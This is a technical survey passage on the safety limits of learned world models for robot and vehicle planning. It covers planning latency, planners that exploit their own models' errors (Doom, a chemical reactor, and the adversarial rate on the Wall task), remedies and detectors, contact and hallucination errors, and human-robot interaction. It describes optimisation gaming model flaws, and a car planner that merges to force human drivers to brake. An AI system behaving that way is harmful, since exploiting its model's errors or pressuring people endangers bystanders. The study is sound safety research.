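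For goals 100 steps away, success in TwoRoom rose from 36% with LeWorldModel to 68% with VLWM, but on Push-T it rose only from 8% to 12%. Du and colleagues chose the best of several planning schedules separately for each result, which inflates VLWM's scores. They also allowed every attempt only 50 steps, even when the recorded movement to the goal had taken 100, so some Push-T failures may have happened because the attempt ran out of steps. The new training also changes the encoder, so it may have improved the distances in latent space as well as the predictions.

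Long jumps can reduce the violation bound. Predicting fifty steps in ten jumps, with an error of 1% per jump, lowers the bound on missed risk from 39.5 points to 9.6. But this holds only if a five-step prediction is as accurate as a one-step prediction, and only for violations visible at the end of a jump. If the gripper enters and leaves the space around the glass within one jump, no predicted state shows the violation.

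### The robot moves while it plans

Longer rollouts also take longer to compute, and a moving robot keeps travelling in the meantime. The next table converts computing times into distances for a delivery robot at 1.5 m/s and a car at 50 km/h. The first three computing times come from small models or single predictions, and none of the systems in the table was driving a vehicle.

| Computation | Time | Delivery robot | Car |
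|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Bansal's safety filter, one check | 0.04 s | 6 cm | 0.6 m |
| DreamZero, one prediction | 0.14 s | 21 cm | 2 m |
| Nath and colleagues' robust planner, one step of the rope task | 0.65 s | 1 m | 9 m |
| Cosmos, one action in Meta's robot test | 4 minutes | 360 m | 3.3 km |

On a single graphics card, ID-WM needed 53 seconds of computation to reach one goal, and the single-level planner needed 17. Those totals cover several rounds of planning, but the delivery robot would still travel 80 m in 53 seconds.

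A delay adds to the stopping distance. If the cart's controller takes 0.65 seconds to react at 10 m/s, the cart needs 16.5 m to stop instead of 10 m. A careful planner therefore first predicts where the machine will be when the plan is ready, and plans from there. In the rope task, with one step every 0.05 seconds, predicting across the same delay would take 13 extra steps. At an error of 1% per step, those steps alone add 12 percentage points to the amount of risk that the rollout can fail to detect.

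*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, by Wang, Syed and colleagues, presents a video model that predicts 15 frames per second, fast enough for a person to steer a simulated robot, and stays stable for ten minutes. But if each frame covers a fifteenth of a second, the model takes two seconds to simulate two seconds, and comparing 300 two-second plans one after another would take ten minutes. A planner needs a model that runs much faster than real time, or many copies running at once.

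With a fixed amount of computation, a designer can simulate many short plans or a few long ones. To use no more computation than the five-step planner, Alrasheed and colleagues' thirty-step planner simulated 17 candidate plans instead of 100. It still succeeded more often, but simulating fewer candidates makes it more likely that none satisfies the constraints.

A hierarchy may reduce or increase computation. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* describes HWM, a two-level planner that succeeded more often while using up to three times less computation for planning. ID-WM took about three times as long as its single-level counterpart because its upper level runs a diffusion model for every sample.

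A vision-language-action model can also narrow the search. Alrasheed and colleagues had a version of π0 propose eight movements at every step, then used the world model and subgoals from demonstrations to choose among them. The success rate rose from 65% to 77%. On tasks with new objects or movements, it stayed near zero because none of the proposed movements was good.

A robot arm can stand still while its planner works if nothing else at the table moves, but a car has to keep driving while it plans. The car therefore needs a fast check on every command, and a slow world model is useful at most for suggesting where to go next.

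## When the planner exploits the model's mistakes

A faster computer lets a planner compare more plans before each movement. This does not always lead to better movements, because a larger search also finds more plans that would work worse than the model predicts.

### Why the winning plan looks too good

Suppose 300 plans all have a true cost of 10, and the model's predictions are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost, typically about 7.1. With 9,000 plans, as many as a full search with the cross-entropy method (CEM) simulates, the lowest prediction drops to about 6.2, although the true cost is still 10. Decision analysts use the term *optimizer's curse* for this effect, in which predictions that are unbiased across all plans can still be far too optimistic for the chosen plan.

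Real models also make larger errors in some situations than in others. Suppose the 300 plans are all equally good, but 290 are familiar movements, with errors of about 0.1, and ten are unfamiliar, with errors of about 1. The planner will pick one of the ten unfamiliar plans about 99% of the time, because those are the only plans whose costs the model can badly underestimate. A planner that searches for low predicted cost therefore tends to choose plans for which the model is least reliable.

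### A check that misses one unsafe plan in a hundred

Even if a safety check misses few unsafe plans, the planner can still choose one almost every time. Suppose a planner has 1,000 candidate plans for reaching the spoon. Of these, 900 are unsafe shortcuts past the glass, and all of them score better than the 100 safe plans. Before the planner compares scores, a check accepts every safe plan and rejects each unsafe one with 99% probability. If the check's mistakes are independent, the chance that it rejects all 900 shortcuts is 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.01%. In the other 99.99% of cases, at least one shortcut gets through and the planner chooses an unsafe plan.

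On average, nine shortcuts pass the check, so a planner that picked at random from the accepted plans would choose an unsafe one only about 8% of the time. To keep the risk at 1% for a planner that picks the best-scoring plan, the check could miss no more than about one unsafe plan in 90,000.

A check's mistakes are rarely independent, because it tends to misjudge similar plans in the same way. If the 900 shortcuts fall into 30 equal groups and the check gives every plan in a group the same verdict, the chance that at least one gets through drops to 26%. If it gives all 900 the same verdict, the chance is 1%, although this is again an average, and the check may always fail in some kinds of scene. But correlated mistakes can also make CEM's search more dangerous. A shortcut that gets through in the first iteration helps set the next bell curves, which then produce similar shortcuts that the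 check is likely to miss too.

The risk also depends on when the check runs. If the planner submits only its best-scoring plan, an unsafe plan passes 1% of the time, and otherwise the robot uses its backup policy. If the planner submits the next-best plan after every refusal, the risk rises again, to 63% after 100 plans. Even the 1% assumes that the check's mistakes are unrelated to the planner's scores. If the check and the scores come from the same world model, an error that makes a shortcut score well may also make it look safe.

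### Early examples

In one task from the video game Doom, monsters shoot fireballs at the player, whose score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained a policy for this task entirely inside a learned model. In the first experiments, the policy found ways of moving that worked in the model but not in the real game. In some rollouts they kept the monsters from firing at all, and they could also make a fireball vanish as it began to form.

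Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions more random, which they controlled with a temperature setting:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The policy with the best score in the model did no better in the real game than random actions, which score about 210. Choosing the temperature by the score in the model would have selected the worst setting. Raising the temperature made the model more random and its errors harder to exploit, but the real score fell again at the highest temperature.

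Boney, Di Palo and colleagues found the same problem in planning in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019). They trained a network on about 500,000 steps of a simulated chemical reactor run by its ordinary controllers, then searched for valve settings that would quickly raise production by 30%. The resulting plan moved the valves abruptly. The outcome was far from what the network had predicted, and the pressure exceeded the reactor's limit.

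Boney and colleagues describe planning as "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". An adversarial attack optimises an input until a trained network gives the wrong answer. For example, Tian and colleagues produced a mosaic of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels as a tabby cat with 99% probability. A planner similarly optimises actions until the model predicts success.

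To discourage such plans, Boney and colleagues trained a second network to remove noise from recorded trajectories. This network makes large corrections to trajectories that differ from its training data, so the planner can use the size of the correction as a penalty. With the penalty, the reactor reached its targets in about ten hours, much sooner than under its ordinary controllers. But a planner that avoids unfamiliar trajectories also explores less. In the simulated running tasks, the robots learned quickly at first but stopped improving after about ten episodes.

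### When a longer search makes the plan worse

Tian and colleagues measured this effect in recent latent world models. They ran CEM with its released settings and executed its current plan in the simulator after every iteration. In the Wall task, a dot has to pass through a door between two rooms. With DINO-WM as the model, the plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 iterations, 39% after 30 (the standard number), and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling while the real cost rose.

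On Wall, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved. Tian and colleagues call this share the *adversarial rate*. They measured it for thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. It was between 14% and 68% in seven of them and at most 8% in the other six, including zero for DINO-WM on Push-T and PointMaze. The highest rate came from model predictive path integral control (MPPI) on Wall, so the problem isn't specific to CEM. LeWorldModel with CEM had a rate of 47% on Reacher, a simulated arm, and 16% on Cube, where an arm moves a cube.

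The selection effect is visible in the candidates' costs. On Wall, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20. By then, more than half of the predicted difference that guided the planner's choice was model error.

Checking the prediction for warning signs was at best modestly better than chance at identifying failing plans in tests by Tian and colleagues. They took pairs of plans, one that failed and one that succeeded, and measured how often each of several scores rated the failing plan as more suspicious. Chance would be 50%. Predicted cost was right in 51% of pairs on Wall and 55% on Cube, and distance from the training data did slightly worse than chance. The best of the other scores based on the prediction reached 56% and 63%. The planner had selected plans whose predicted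 futures looked successful, so nearly all the failing plans ended in predicted states as close to the training data as a real image would be. A person watching such a prediction would see an ordinary, successful movement.

The main cause on Wall was an error in the released data. The dot moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and its validation loss looked normal, but it predicted only half the true change in the dot's position for each action. The planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, success rose from 39% to 82%, and the adversarial rate fell to 5%.

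The results on Wall are therefore weak evidence of how often plans fail when the data are clean, but they show that a search can find an error that the usual tests miss. Lower prediction error does not protect a planner from such mistakes either. Correcting LeWorldModel's internal statistics on the TwoRoom task cut its validation loss by four fifths, but the adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

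### Limiting the search

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies. The table gives the success rate of a single plan without replanning:

| Remedy | Wall | Cube | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% | – |
| Limit actions to the recorded range | 52% | 61% | The range of the training data |
| Stop the search early | 56% | 68% | Trial runs to choose when to stop |
| Penalise disagreement in an ensemble | 61% | – | Four more predictors |
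| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | One small extra network |
| Correct the position labels | 82% | – | Knowledge of the error, and retraining |

Limiting actions to the recorded range removes only the crudest exploits. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions fell outside that range even without limits, and the failing plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. On TwoRoom, the limits reduced success from 77% to 70%.

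Stopping early saves computation, but a designer must first find out when the plans begin to degrade. Tian and colleagues did this by executing plans on about 50 separate problems. That is easy in a simulator, but a real arm may knock over the glass during these tests. Tripling the number of candidates per iteration was no substitute for stopping early, as it raised success on Wall only to 45% and lowered it on Cube to 59%.

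### Penalising disagreement

An ensemble can steer the search away from situations where its networks disagree. Li and colleagues adapted their uncertainty penalty for the walking robot ANYmal from *MOPO*, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), which reduces the reward at every simulated step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error. If u is at least as large as the true error for every state and action, and λ is large enough, then every policy, including the one the search selects, gets at least as much reward in reality as in the penalised model. An average error rate, such as the 1% in the glass example, does not guarantee this.

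The guarantee can require a large penalty. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, λ has to be γ/(1 − γ), or 99 when γ is 0.99. A total variation error of one percentage point then subtracts 0.99, nearly the maximum reward for a step. The condition on u also can't be verified when the true dynamics are unknown. Yu and colleagues estimate the error from the variance that their networks predict, and describe this as a heuristic.

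*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) cuts the rollout off instead. If any two of four networks disagree by more than a threshold, the simulated robot enters a permanent halt state and receives a penalty at every step. In tests on three simulated running and hopping robots, the reward in the model never substantially exceeded the real one, while policies trained without the halt state could get worse after a few hundred updates. Yu and colleagues argue that their softer penalty has an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. That may help a simulated runner, but a robot arm can break a glass with a single risky action.

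Frauenknecht and colleagues explain why cutting rollouts short can work. They define model exploitation as the amount by which the model overestimates a policy's return, and bound this amount by the model's worst error in the region where training uses the model. Shrinking that region can therefore reduce exploitation even if the model doesn't improve. They report that their method, Dyna-SAuR, which counts uncertain regions as failures, had about a hundredth as many failures as methods that limit average cost, but it has no rigorous guarantee.

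Networks trained on the same mislabelled positions can all learn the same error, which may be why the ensemble penalty reached only 61% on Wall.

Removing unreliable rollouts also doesn't make a policy safe if its reward doesn't penalize crashes enough. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues trained a DreamerV3 agent, using ensemble disagreement to discard unreliable rollouts and to reward exploration. In the driving simulator CARLA, the agent's average reward rose from 375 to 476 and its distance from 391 to 502 metres. Its crash intensity also rose, from 2,449 to 3,064, but stayed about the same per metre driven.

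### Training on the worst nearby error

Another approach is to change the model so that it has fewer errors to exploit. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) first tried retraining DINO-WM on the planner's own mistakes. They ran the planner's plans in a simulator to see where they really led, then added the results to the training data. This raised the success rate from 68% to 88% on PointMaze but made no difference on Push-T or Wall.

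Their second method, adversarial fine-tuning, needs no simulator. For each recorded transition, it finds the small change to the latent state and action that most increases the prediction error. It then trains the model to predict the original next state despite that change. The success rate of gradient-based planning with replanning rose from 76% to 92% on Push-T, from 80% to 96% on Wall and from 42% to 76% on Reacher. The gradient-based planner matched or beat CEM on five of six simulated tasks and took about a tenth of the time.

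The method may make safety checks less reliable. It trains the model to predict the same result for slightly different actions, which gives the planner a smoother cost function to minimize. But checking a 2 cm clearance depends on small differences between actions. Agrawal and colleagues measured whether plans reached their goals, so their results don't show whether the model still predicts the effects of such differences accurately.

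They also found almost no gap between CEM's predicted and real costs on PointMaze, which suggested that CEM was robust to model errors. Tian and colleagues found no adversarial plans with DINO-WM and CEM on PointMaze either, but the result did not carry over to Wall.

*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) presents a method that trains the predictor to compare an action's real consequences with those of alternatives. The method improved planning with LeWorldModel and reduced the real planning error.

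### Reading the actions back

The round-trip check that Tian and colleagues propose leaves the world model unchanged. Like ACID, it compares the planned actions with those inferred from the predicted transitions. But these world models predict only one latent state for every five actions. A dot that moves one unit at the first action and then waits ends up in the same place as a dot that waits and moves at the fifth. The two latent states cannot reveal which happened, so the check infers only the sum of the five actions. It then adds a penalty to the predicted cost:

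new cost = predicted cost + λr

where r is the average squared difference between the planned sums and the inferred ones. A plan scores badly if its actions do not match the movement that the model predicts for them.

The check added at most 3.1% to the planning time. It improved the success rate in all seven combinations with a high adversarial rate, though two of the gains were not statistically significant. The largest gain was on Wall with a third model, JEPA-WM, where success with MPPI rose from 56% to 94%. On Reacher, where the effects of successive actions do not simply add up, success rose only from 37% to 41%. In combinations that rarely produced adversarial plans, the check brought no significant gain, and with JEPA-WM on Push-T success fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the adversarial rate before using the check.

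A longer search may exploit the check as well. On Wall with DINO-WM, success with the check fell from 76% after 30 iterations to 65% after 60. The check also only adds a penalty, so rejecting a plan outright would require a threshold on r. The study does not establish one that reliably separates good plans from bad.

### Does replanning repair a bad plan?

A robot can carry out part of a plan, observe the result and plan again, so it need not finish a bad plan. On Wall, CEM's first plan solved 54% of the problems, and a second plan raised the total to 88%, almost the same as with the round-trip check (89%). But the protocol stopped each search after 10 iterations, before the plans began to degrade, so it tested replanning only with fairly good plans. On Cube, success with replanning was 70% for CEM alone and 81% with the check.

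Replanning can make exploitation worse. Boney and colleagues point out that a controller starting each search from its previous solution effectively optimises for more iterations before every action. When they used a gradient-based planner this way on half-cheetah, it failed completely without their penalty.

The more serious limitation is that replanning starts from the state the last action produced. A dot on the wrong side of a wall can go back through the door, but an arm that has tipped over a glass cannot undo that by replanning. The new observation corrects the starting state but not the model, which is why the cart with worn brakes still hit the wall despite replanning every tenth of a second.

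When a mistake can't be undone, each new plan adds to the risk of making it. Suppose an arm replans ten times a second for 20 seconds, and each plan has an independent one in 1,000 chance of beginning with a movement that tips the glass. The chance of tipping it is then 18%. The next plan would probably repair a mistake that the arm could undo, but it can't undo this one. The movement therefore has to be rejected before the arm makes it, by a check that doesn't rely on the prediction the planner has just exploited.

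## Wrong predictions about contact, unfamiliar scenes and people

A dynamics model can wrongly predict the result of a plan even when no planner has optimised that plan. Robot models are least reliable when the robot's hand touches something, when the scene differs from the training data, and when a person is nearby.

### Why contact is hard to predict

While an arm moves through free air, small errors stay small. If the model places the hand a millimetre too far left, its next prediction is also about a millimetre off. At contact, an error of a millimetre can make the predicted force badly wrong. Suppose a tabletop yields by one millimetre for every 50 newtons. There is no force on a fingertip just above the surface, but if the fingertip is a millimetre lower, the force is about 50 newtons, the weight of five litres of water. An error of a millimetre can also make a gripper miss a spoon's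 handle.

Friction adds an unknown. A finger that pushes a glass sideways makes it slide if it pushes low and tip over if it pushes high. For a slow, horizontal push, the glass tips if

h > r/μ

where h is the height of the finger above the table, r is the radius of the glass's base, and μ is the coefficient of friction between glass and table. Suppose r is 3 cm and the finger pushes at a height of 7 cm. If μ is 0.4, the limit is 7.5 cm and the glass slides. If μ is 0.5, the limit is 6 cm and the glass falls over. A camera cannot measure μ, and a wet patch on the table changes it.

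An analytic contact model describes the finger and the glass with a gap g and a contact force N that satisfy

g ≥ 0, N ≥ 0, gN = 0

The two objects are either apart, with no force between them, or touching. The sideways friction force can't exceed μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction and N is the force pressing the objects together. These equations also hold for glasses that nobody has recorded, but they need the shape, position and friction of every object. If an engineer enters 0.4 for μ and the true value is 0.5, the model can wrongly predict that the glass will slide, with no uncertainty attached to the prediction.

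Planning with these equations is also difficult. Each contact point can be apart, sticking or sliding, so four contact points over ten steps allow 3⁴⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁹. The MIT Cheetah's controller avoided choosing among such combinations by fixing in advance when each foot would touch the ground. Gradient-based planners have another problem. While the finger is not touching the glass, a small change in the plan has no effect on the glass, so the gradient contains no information about how to move it.

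A model learned from images needs no value for the friction coefficient μ, and it may learn from examples that wet glasses behave differently. But if it cannot predict whether the glass will slide or tip, training on squared error makes it predict the average, a half-tipped glass that never occurs. A generative model samples one of the two outcomes instead, and may sample the harmless one. Small objects also have little effect on a loss computed over pixels. A spoon that measures 40 by 10 pixels covers less than 1% of a 224 by 224 image, so a model can leave the spoon out of its prediction and still have a low loss.

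Unlike a learned model, the analytic model at least has an explicit number for its main unknown, the friction coefficient μ, which an engineer can vary. An engineer who believes μ lies between 0.3 and 0.7 can require the finger to push below 4.3 cm, where the glass slides for every value in that range.

### Replaying real movements

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well video models predict contact. The researchers recorded robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. They then gave seven world models the first camera image and the recorded actions, and each model generated a video of what should happen next. Most test recordings last about two minutes, and roughly 40% of the attempts in them fail. In one example, the real gripper misses the fruit, but the model's video shows a successful grasp.

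One of the benchmark's scores measures outcomes. The language model GPT-5.5 writes short statements about the real result, such as which fruit is in which basket, and then checks them against the predicted image. Another score measures how closely the arm and the handled objects follow their real positions. Both run from 0 to 100. These are the results for the five models tested on AgiBot's G2 robot, with a person operating it:

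| Model | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, whole recording | Position, first 30 s | Position, whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |

The position score combines results for the arm and the object, which differ widely. In the first 30 seconds, Nvidia's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 on the arm but 45.4 on the handled object, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model did worse on the object than on the arm or hand, both with the two robots and with human hands. The commands largely determine where the arm goes, but the object's motion depends on contact.

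A model can follow the arm closely and still predict the wrong result. In one drawer task, a prediction scored 80.8 for position but zero for outcome because it showed the drawer open after the robot had closed it. GE-Sim 2.0 did best overall, perhaps because it receives the planned hand positions drawn into each camera image. Its developers had pretrained it on the G1, an older AgiBot robot, which may also have helped. On YAM, a different robot, its lead over the next-best model shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8. Duan and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the cause.

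A safety engineer would rate the models lower than these scores suggest. The position score gives full marks for a typical displacement of up to 30 pixels, so it cannot detect an error of a few millimetres. The fruit task's statements cover every fruit whose place is clear, including fruit the robot never touched. GPT-5.5 also grades leniently. In 40 test cases, Duan and colleagues replaced the image of an outcome with an earlier one that contradicted the new statement, and the outcome score fell by only 68% on average.

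In another respect, the test is harder than a safety filter's job, because the benchmark's shortest interval is ten seconds and a filter may need only two seconds of prediction. GE-Sim 2.0's combined score was 86.1 over the first ten seconds and 63.4 over two minutes.

### Why a missed grasp can look like a success

Most recordings of robots come from people demonstrating tasks, usually successfully. A model trained on them learns that an object usually rises with the gripper after the gripper closes. When the image doesn't show clearly whether the fingers are in the right place, the model tends to predict that the grasp will succeed.

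Suppose the gripper looks misaligned in 80% of misses and 10% of successful grasps. If 5% of the recorded grasps miss, a grasp that looks misaligned still succeeds 70% of the time, so a model that shows the most likely outcome will show a success. If 20% of the recorded grasps miss, a grasp that looks misaligned misses 67% of the time, and if 40% miss, it misses 84% of the time. For this reason, Duan and colleagues made about 20% of the attempts in their own training recordings failures or poor executions.

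This bias toward predicting success makes it unreliable to check for failures in the predicted video. Suppose 40 of 100 grasps miss. A model that always predicts success is right 60 times, but a check that relies on it catches none of the misses. Random errors would be less harmful, because some failures would still appear in the predictions. A team using such a model as a check should therefore measure its accuracy on failed attempts separately.

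Sampling several futures helps only if some of them include the miss. In the example with 5% misses, a model that reproduces these odds predicts a miss in 30% of its futures when the gripper is misaligned. A check that samples four futures and rejects the grasp if any of them includes a miss would reject about 75% of such grasps. It would catch most of the misses but also block about three quarters of the misaligned grasps that would have worked.

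Other benchmarks only partly test whether these findings generalise. Khose, Zhang and colleagues evaluated five video models, including Google's Veo 3.1 and two earlier versions of Cosmos, on data from two robots. They scored hallucinated objects separately from task completion, because standard video-quality measures miss the failures that determine whether a policy trained on the videos works. This supports the view that a realistic video can show the wrong content. But they found that no single vision-language model reliably judges whether a robot has completed its task, and that combining several judges does not cancel their biases.

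That is a reason to be cautious about WorldOracle, which relies on GPT-5.5. Its questions concern individual objects rather than the whole task, which should make them easier to answer. In a study, 119 participants' preferences between two predictions agreed with the benchmark's scores 88% to 93% of the time.

Few benchmarks could reveal a success bias. Of the eight earlier benchmarks that Duan and colleagues compare with their own, only one includes failed executions. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of 160 benchmarks, finds that only four carry predictions through to executed actions, and that almost none measures whether a model can predict the results of alternative actions. The evidence for the gap between arm and object is therefore good, but it comes from one benchmark. The evidence for success bias comes more from examples and the composition of the training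 data, because WorldOracle's average scores combine successful and failed attempts.

### Hallucination in unfamiliar scenes

Researchers call a prediction that looks plausible but departs from reality a *hallucination*. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that the main cause is sparse data. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of them, and kept ten for testing. They distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

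- *Perceptual hallucination* begins in the encoder, before the model predicts anything. Shown an unfamiliar maze, the model may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- *Action-marginalised hallucination* means that the model largely ignores the action and predicts what usually happens. A missed grasp that turns into a success may be an example.
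- *Scene-diverging hallucination* develops during a rollout, when the model predicts impossible events. In the video game Pong, for instance, the ball may jump back into play after a player has scored.

Hansen and Wang also propose three detectors, which need no labels and no further training. One turns the predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures the difference:

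u = ‖ẑ − enc(dec(ẑ))‖

The second signal measures how much a prediction still changes in the later steps of generating it from noise. The third compares predictions that start from different random noise. All three signals rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide each by m, the amount of motion.

Hansen and Wang tested the detectors on 9,000 sequences of 24 frames. They measured the quality of each predicted video by how much it improved on repeating the last image, and counted a rollout as divergent if it did not improve on that. The rank correlation between each detector's score and this quality was about −0.80, so high scores usually went with poor predictions. Given one divergent rollout and one good one, the detectors gave the divergent one the higher score in 92% to 94% of cases.

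But the amount of motion alone separated the two groups almost equally well, at 93%. When little moves, a prediction can hardly be more accurate than a repeated image, so a still scene is more likely to count as divergent. Dividing by m raises the detectors' scores in still scenes, which may partly explain their success. Without this division, the second detector's figure fell from 94% to 85%. The detectors were better than motion alone at recognising when the model had ignored the action, at 87% to 89% compared with 80%.

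The evidence that sparse data causes hallucinations is also mixed. In four tasks that Hansen and Wang mapped, hallucinations clustered at the edges of the region the recordings covered. Sampling all tasks equally during training, instead of favouring those with long recordings, improved the rollouts. But if sparse data were the whole explanation, distance from the training data should also detect hallucinations well, and a nearest-neighbour distance identified the divergent rollout in only 73% of pairs.

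More data did help on the ten new tasks. Before further training, a planner using the model scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for random actions. Hansen and Wang then collected 50 recordings per task by seeking out movements that their first detector gave high scores. Training on these raised the planner's score to 0.33, and training on recordings from experts or human players raised it to 0.36. The differences between these sources are uncertain because each task had only three test episodes.

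All of these tests took place in simulation. Hansen and Wang leave open whether the results carry over to much larger models, or to real robots with noisy sensors and hidden objects. Their detector tests also used recorded movements, not adversarial plans.

### When uncertainty fades during a rollout

A robot that checks a rollout needs a warning signal that grows as the prediction gets worse. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement works as that signal in the type of latent dynamics model that Dreamer uses. In four simulated tasks, including running and hopping, they started 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states, then ran the same actions in the simulator to get the true outcomes.

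In rollouts from familiar states, the prediction error grew, but the disagreement between the networks stayed low. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, the disagreement started high and quickly fell to the same low level, while the error kept growing. The predicted latent states seem to drift towards states that were common in training, where the networks agree. A rollout that starts with the hand in an unusual position beside the glass could therefore turn into a prediction of an ordinary reach.

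The model also predicted more reward than the actions earned, probably because the common states were often successful. Berger and colleagues infer the drift from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, which they describe as observations rather than firm proof. They measured the growing gap between error and disagreement.

Models that predict joint angles and speeds directly behave differently. In the same study, such a model became unstable when it started from an unfamiliar state, and its disagreement rose. Li and colleagues likewise found that variance and error increased together in the test on the walking robot ANYmal. A method that works on joint readings therefore may not work on latent states.

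UNISafe, the safety filter that treats high disagreement as a failure, is affected by when in a rollout disagreement is checked. A filter that checks the first steps can still reject a movement that starts in an unfamiliar state. Checking only the end of a long rollout may miss the problem, because disagreement may have fallen again by then. Neither check detects a rollout that starts in a familiar state and goes wrong later.

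Berger and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Hansen and Wang, who used a different kind of model and compared separate sequences. A detector can rank an unfamiliar sequence as riskier than a familiar one and still fail to track how the error grows within either one. A robot needs to track that growth to decide where to cut off a rollout.

### Correcting a prediction

In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) try to detect and repair bad predictions. They add noise to latent states from real recordings and train a small network to find the direction back to the original. Given a prediction from DINO-WM, the network outputs a correction for every patch of the image. A large overall correction indicates a hallucination, and the patches with the largest corrections show where it is. They repair the prediction by moving its latent state a short way in the direction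 the network outputs.

Given a good and a bad prediction, the network identified the bad one 80% of the time on Wall and 69% on PointMaze, two simulated navigation tasks. Repairing a single prediction reduced its error by 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze. When Alrasheed and colleagues repaired every step of a rollout on Wall, this lowered the error after nine steps by 3.5%. The error was growing by about 4% per step at that point, so the repairs extended the useful horizon by less than one step.

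MEND is also poorly suited to detecting when the model predicts a successful grasp but the gripper would miss. Alrasheed and colleagues distinguish states that no action could produce from states that a different action would have produced. A gripper holding a fruit belongs to the second group. Their detector uses the current and predicted states but not the action, so it has no basis for rejecting a state that a different action could have produced.

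Alrasheed and colleagues also tried a detector that infers the action from the predicted change and compares it with the actual action. On the Wall task it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The round-trip check of Tian and colleagues works on a similar principle and greatly improved planning on the same task. But that check was used on plans that a search had pushed towards the model's errors, whereas the MEND test used recorded movements. Alrasheed and colleagues have not yet tested their method with a controller.

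### People respond to the robot

Unlike a glass, a person may step aside when an arm approaches. A planner misses this response if it first forecasts where people will walk and then plans around that forecast.

Suppose a delivery robot meets a person in a corridor 3 m wide. Each is half a metre wide. The forecast puts the person in the middle of the corridor, with a margin on each side that grows by 0.6 m per second because the person may veer either way. If they will meet in two seconds, the margin is 1.2 m, so the robot's centre has to stay 1.7 m from the person's forecast position, but the walls allow at most 1.25 m. The planner finds no acceptable plan and the robot stops, although two people could easily pass each other here.

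Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the Robot*. They argued that better forecasts of each person cannot solve it. In a dense crowd, there may be no gap even if the robot predicts exactly where everyone would walk if it weren't there, because people make room for one another as they go.

Their solution is interactive prediction, which forecasts the paths of the robot and the people together. For a robot path r and a person's path h, the joint probability has the form

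p(r, h) ∝ p(r) p(h) ψ(r, h)

where ψ is close to 1 if the two paths stay apart and close to 0 if they collide. Suppose the person is equally likely to choose either side of the corridor. With separate forecasts, the robot has a 50% chance of conflict whichever side it takes. If ψ is 0.02 when both choose the same side and 1 when they choose different sides, the chance falls to 0.02/1.02, or about 2%.

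The lower figure assumes that the person notices the robot. If one person in ten is looking at a phone and chooses a side without noticing it, the chance of conflict rises to about 7%. An interactive model that leaves out such people solves the freezing problem by underestimating the risk.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the approach with a real robot in a university cafeteria. Over 488 runs, a planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best interactive planner. This is good evidence that modelling cooperation helps among people walking close together, but it is little evidence about drivers, who have less time to react.

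A planner with an interactive model can also use people's reactions to reach its goal. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) modelled a human driver as pursuing a reward learned from driving data. In some of the resulting plans, the car merged in front of the driver to make them slow down.

Such a plan may be unsafe if the other driver doesn't react as predicted. Suppose a car merges 12 m ahead of another that is travelling 5 m/s faster. If the other driver reacts after one second and brakes at 2 m/s², the second car closes 11.25 m of the gap and they don't collide. If the driver takes two seconds to react, the second car would need a gap of more than 16.25 m, so they collide. A planner that searches for the quickest merge will choose gaps that are just large enough for the predicted reaction.

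A model trained on recordings can also mispredict how people will react to a robot. Suppose an operator drives a delivery robot forward only after a pedestrian nods to let it pass. In the recordings, pedestrians nearly always wait when the robot moves forward. If the nod is too small to see in the camera images, the model learns that moving forward makes people wait, and a planner that uses it may drive towards people to clear the way.

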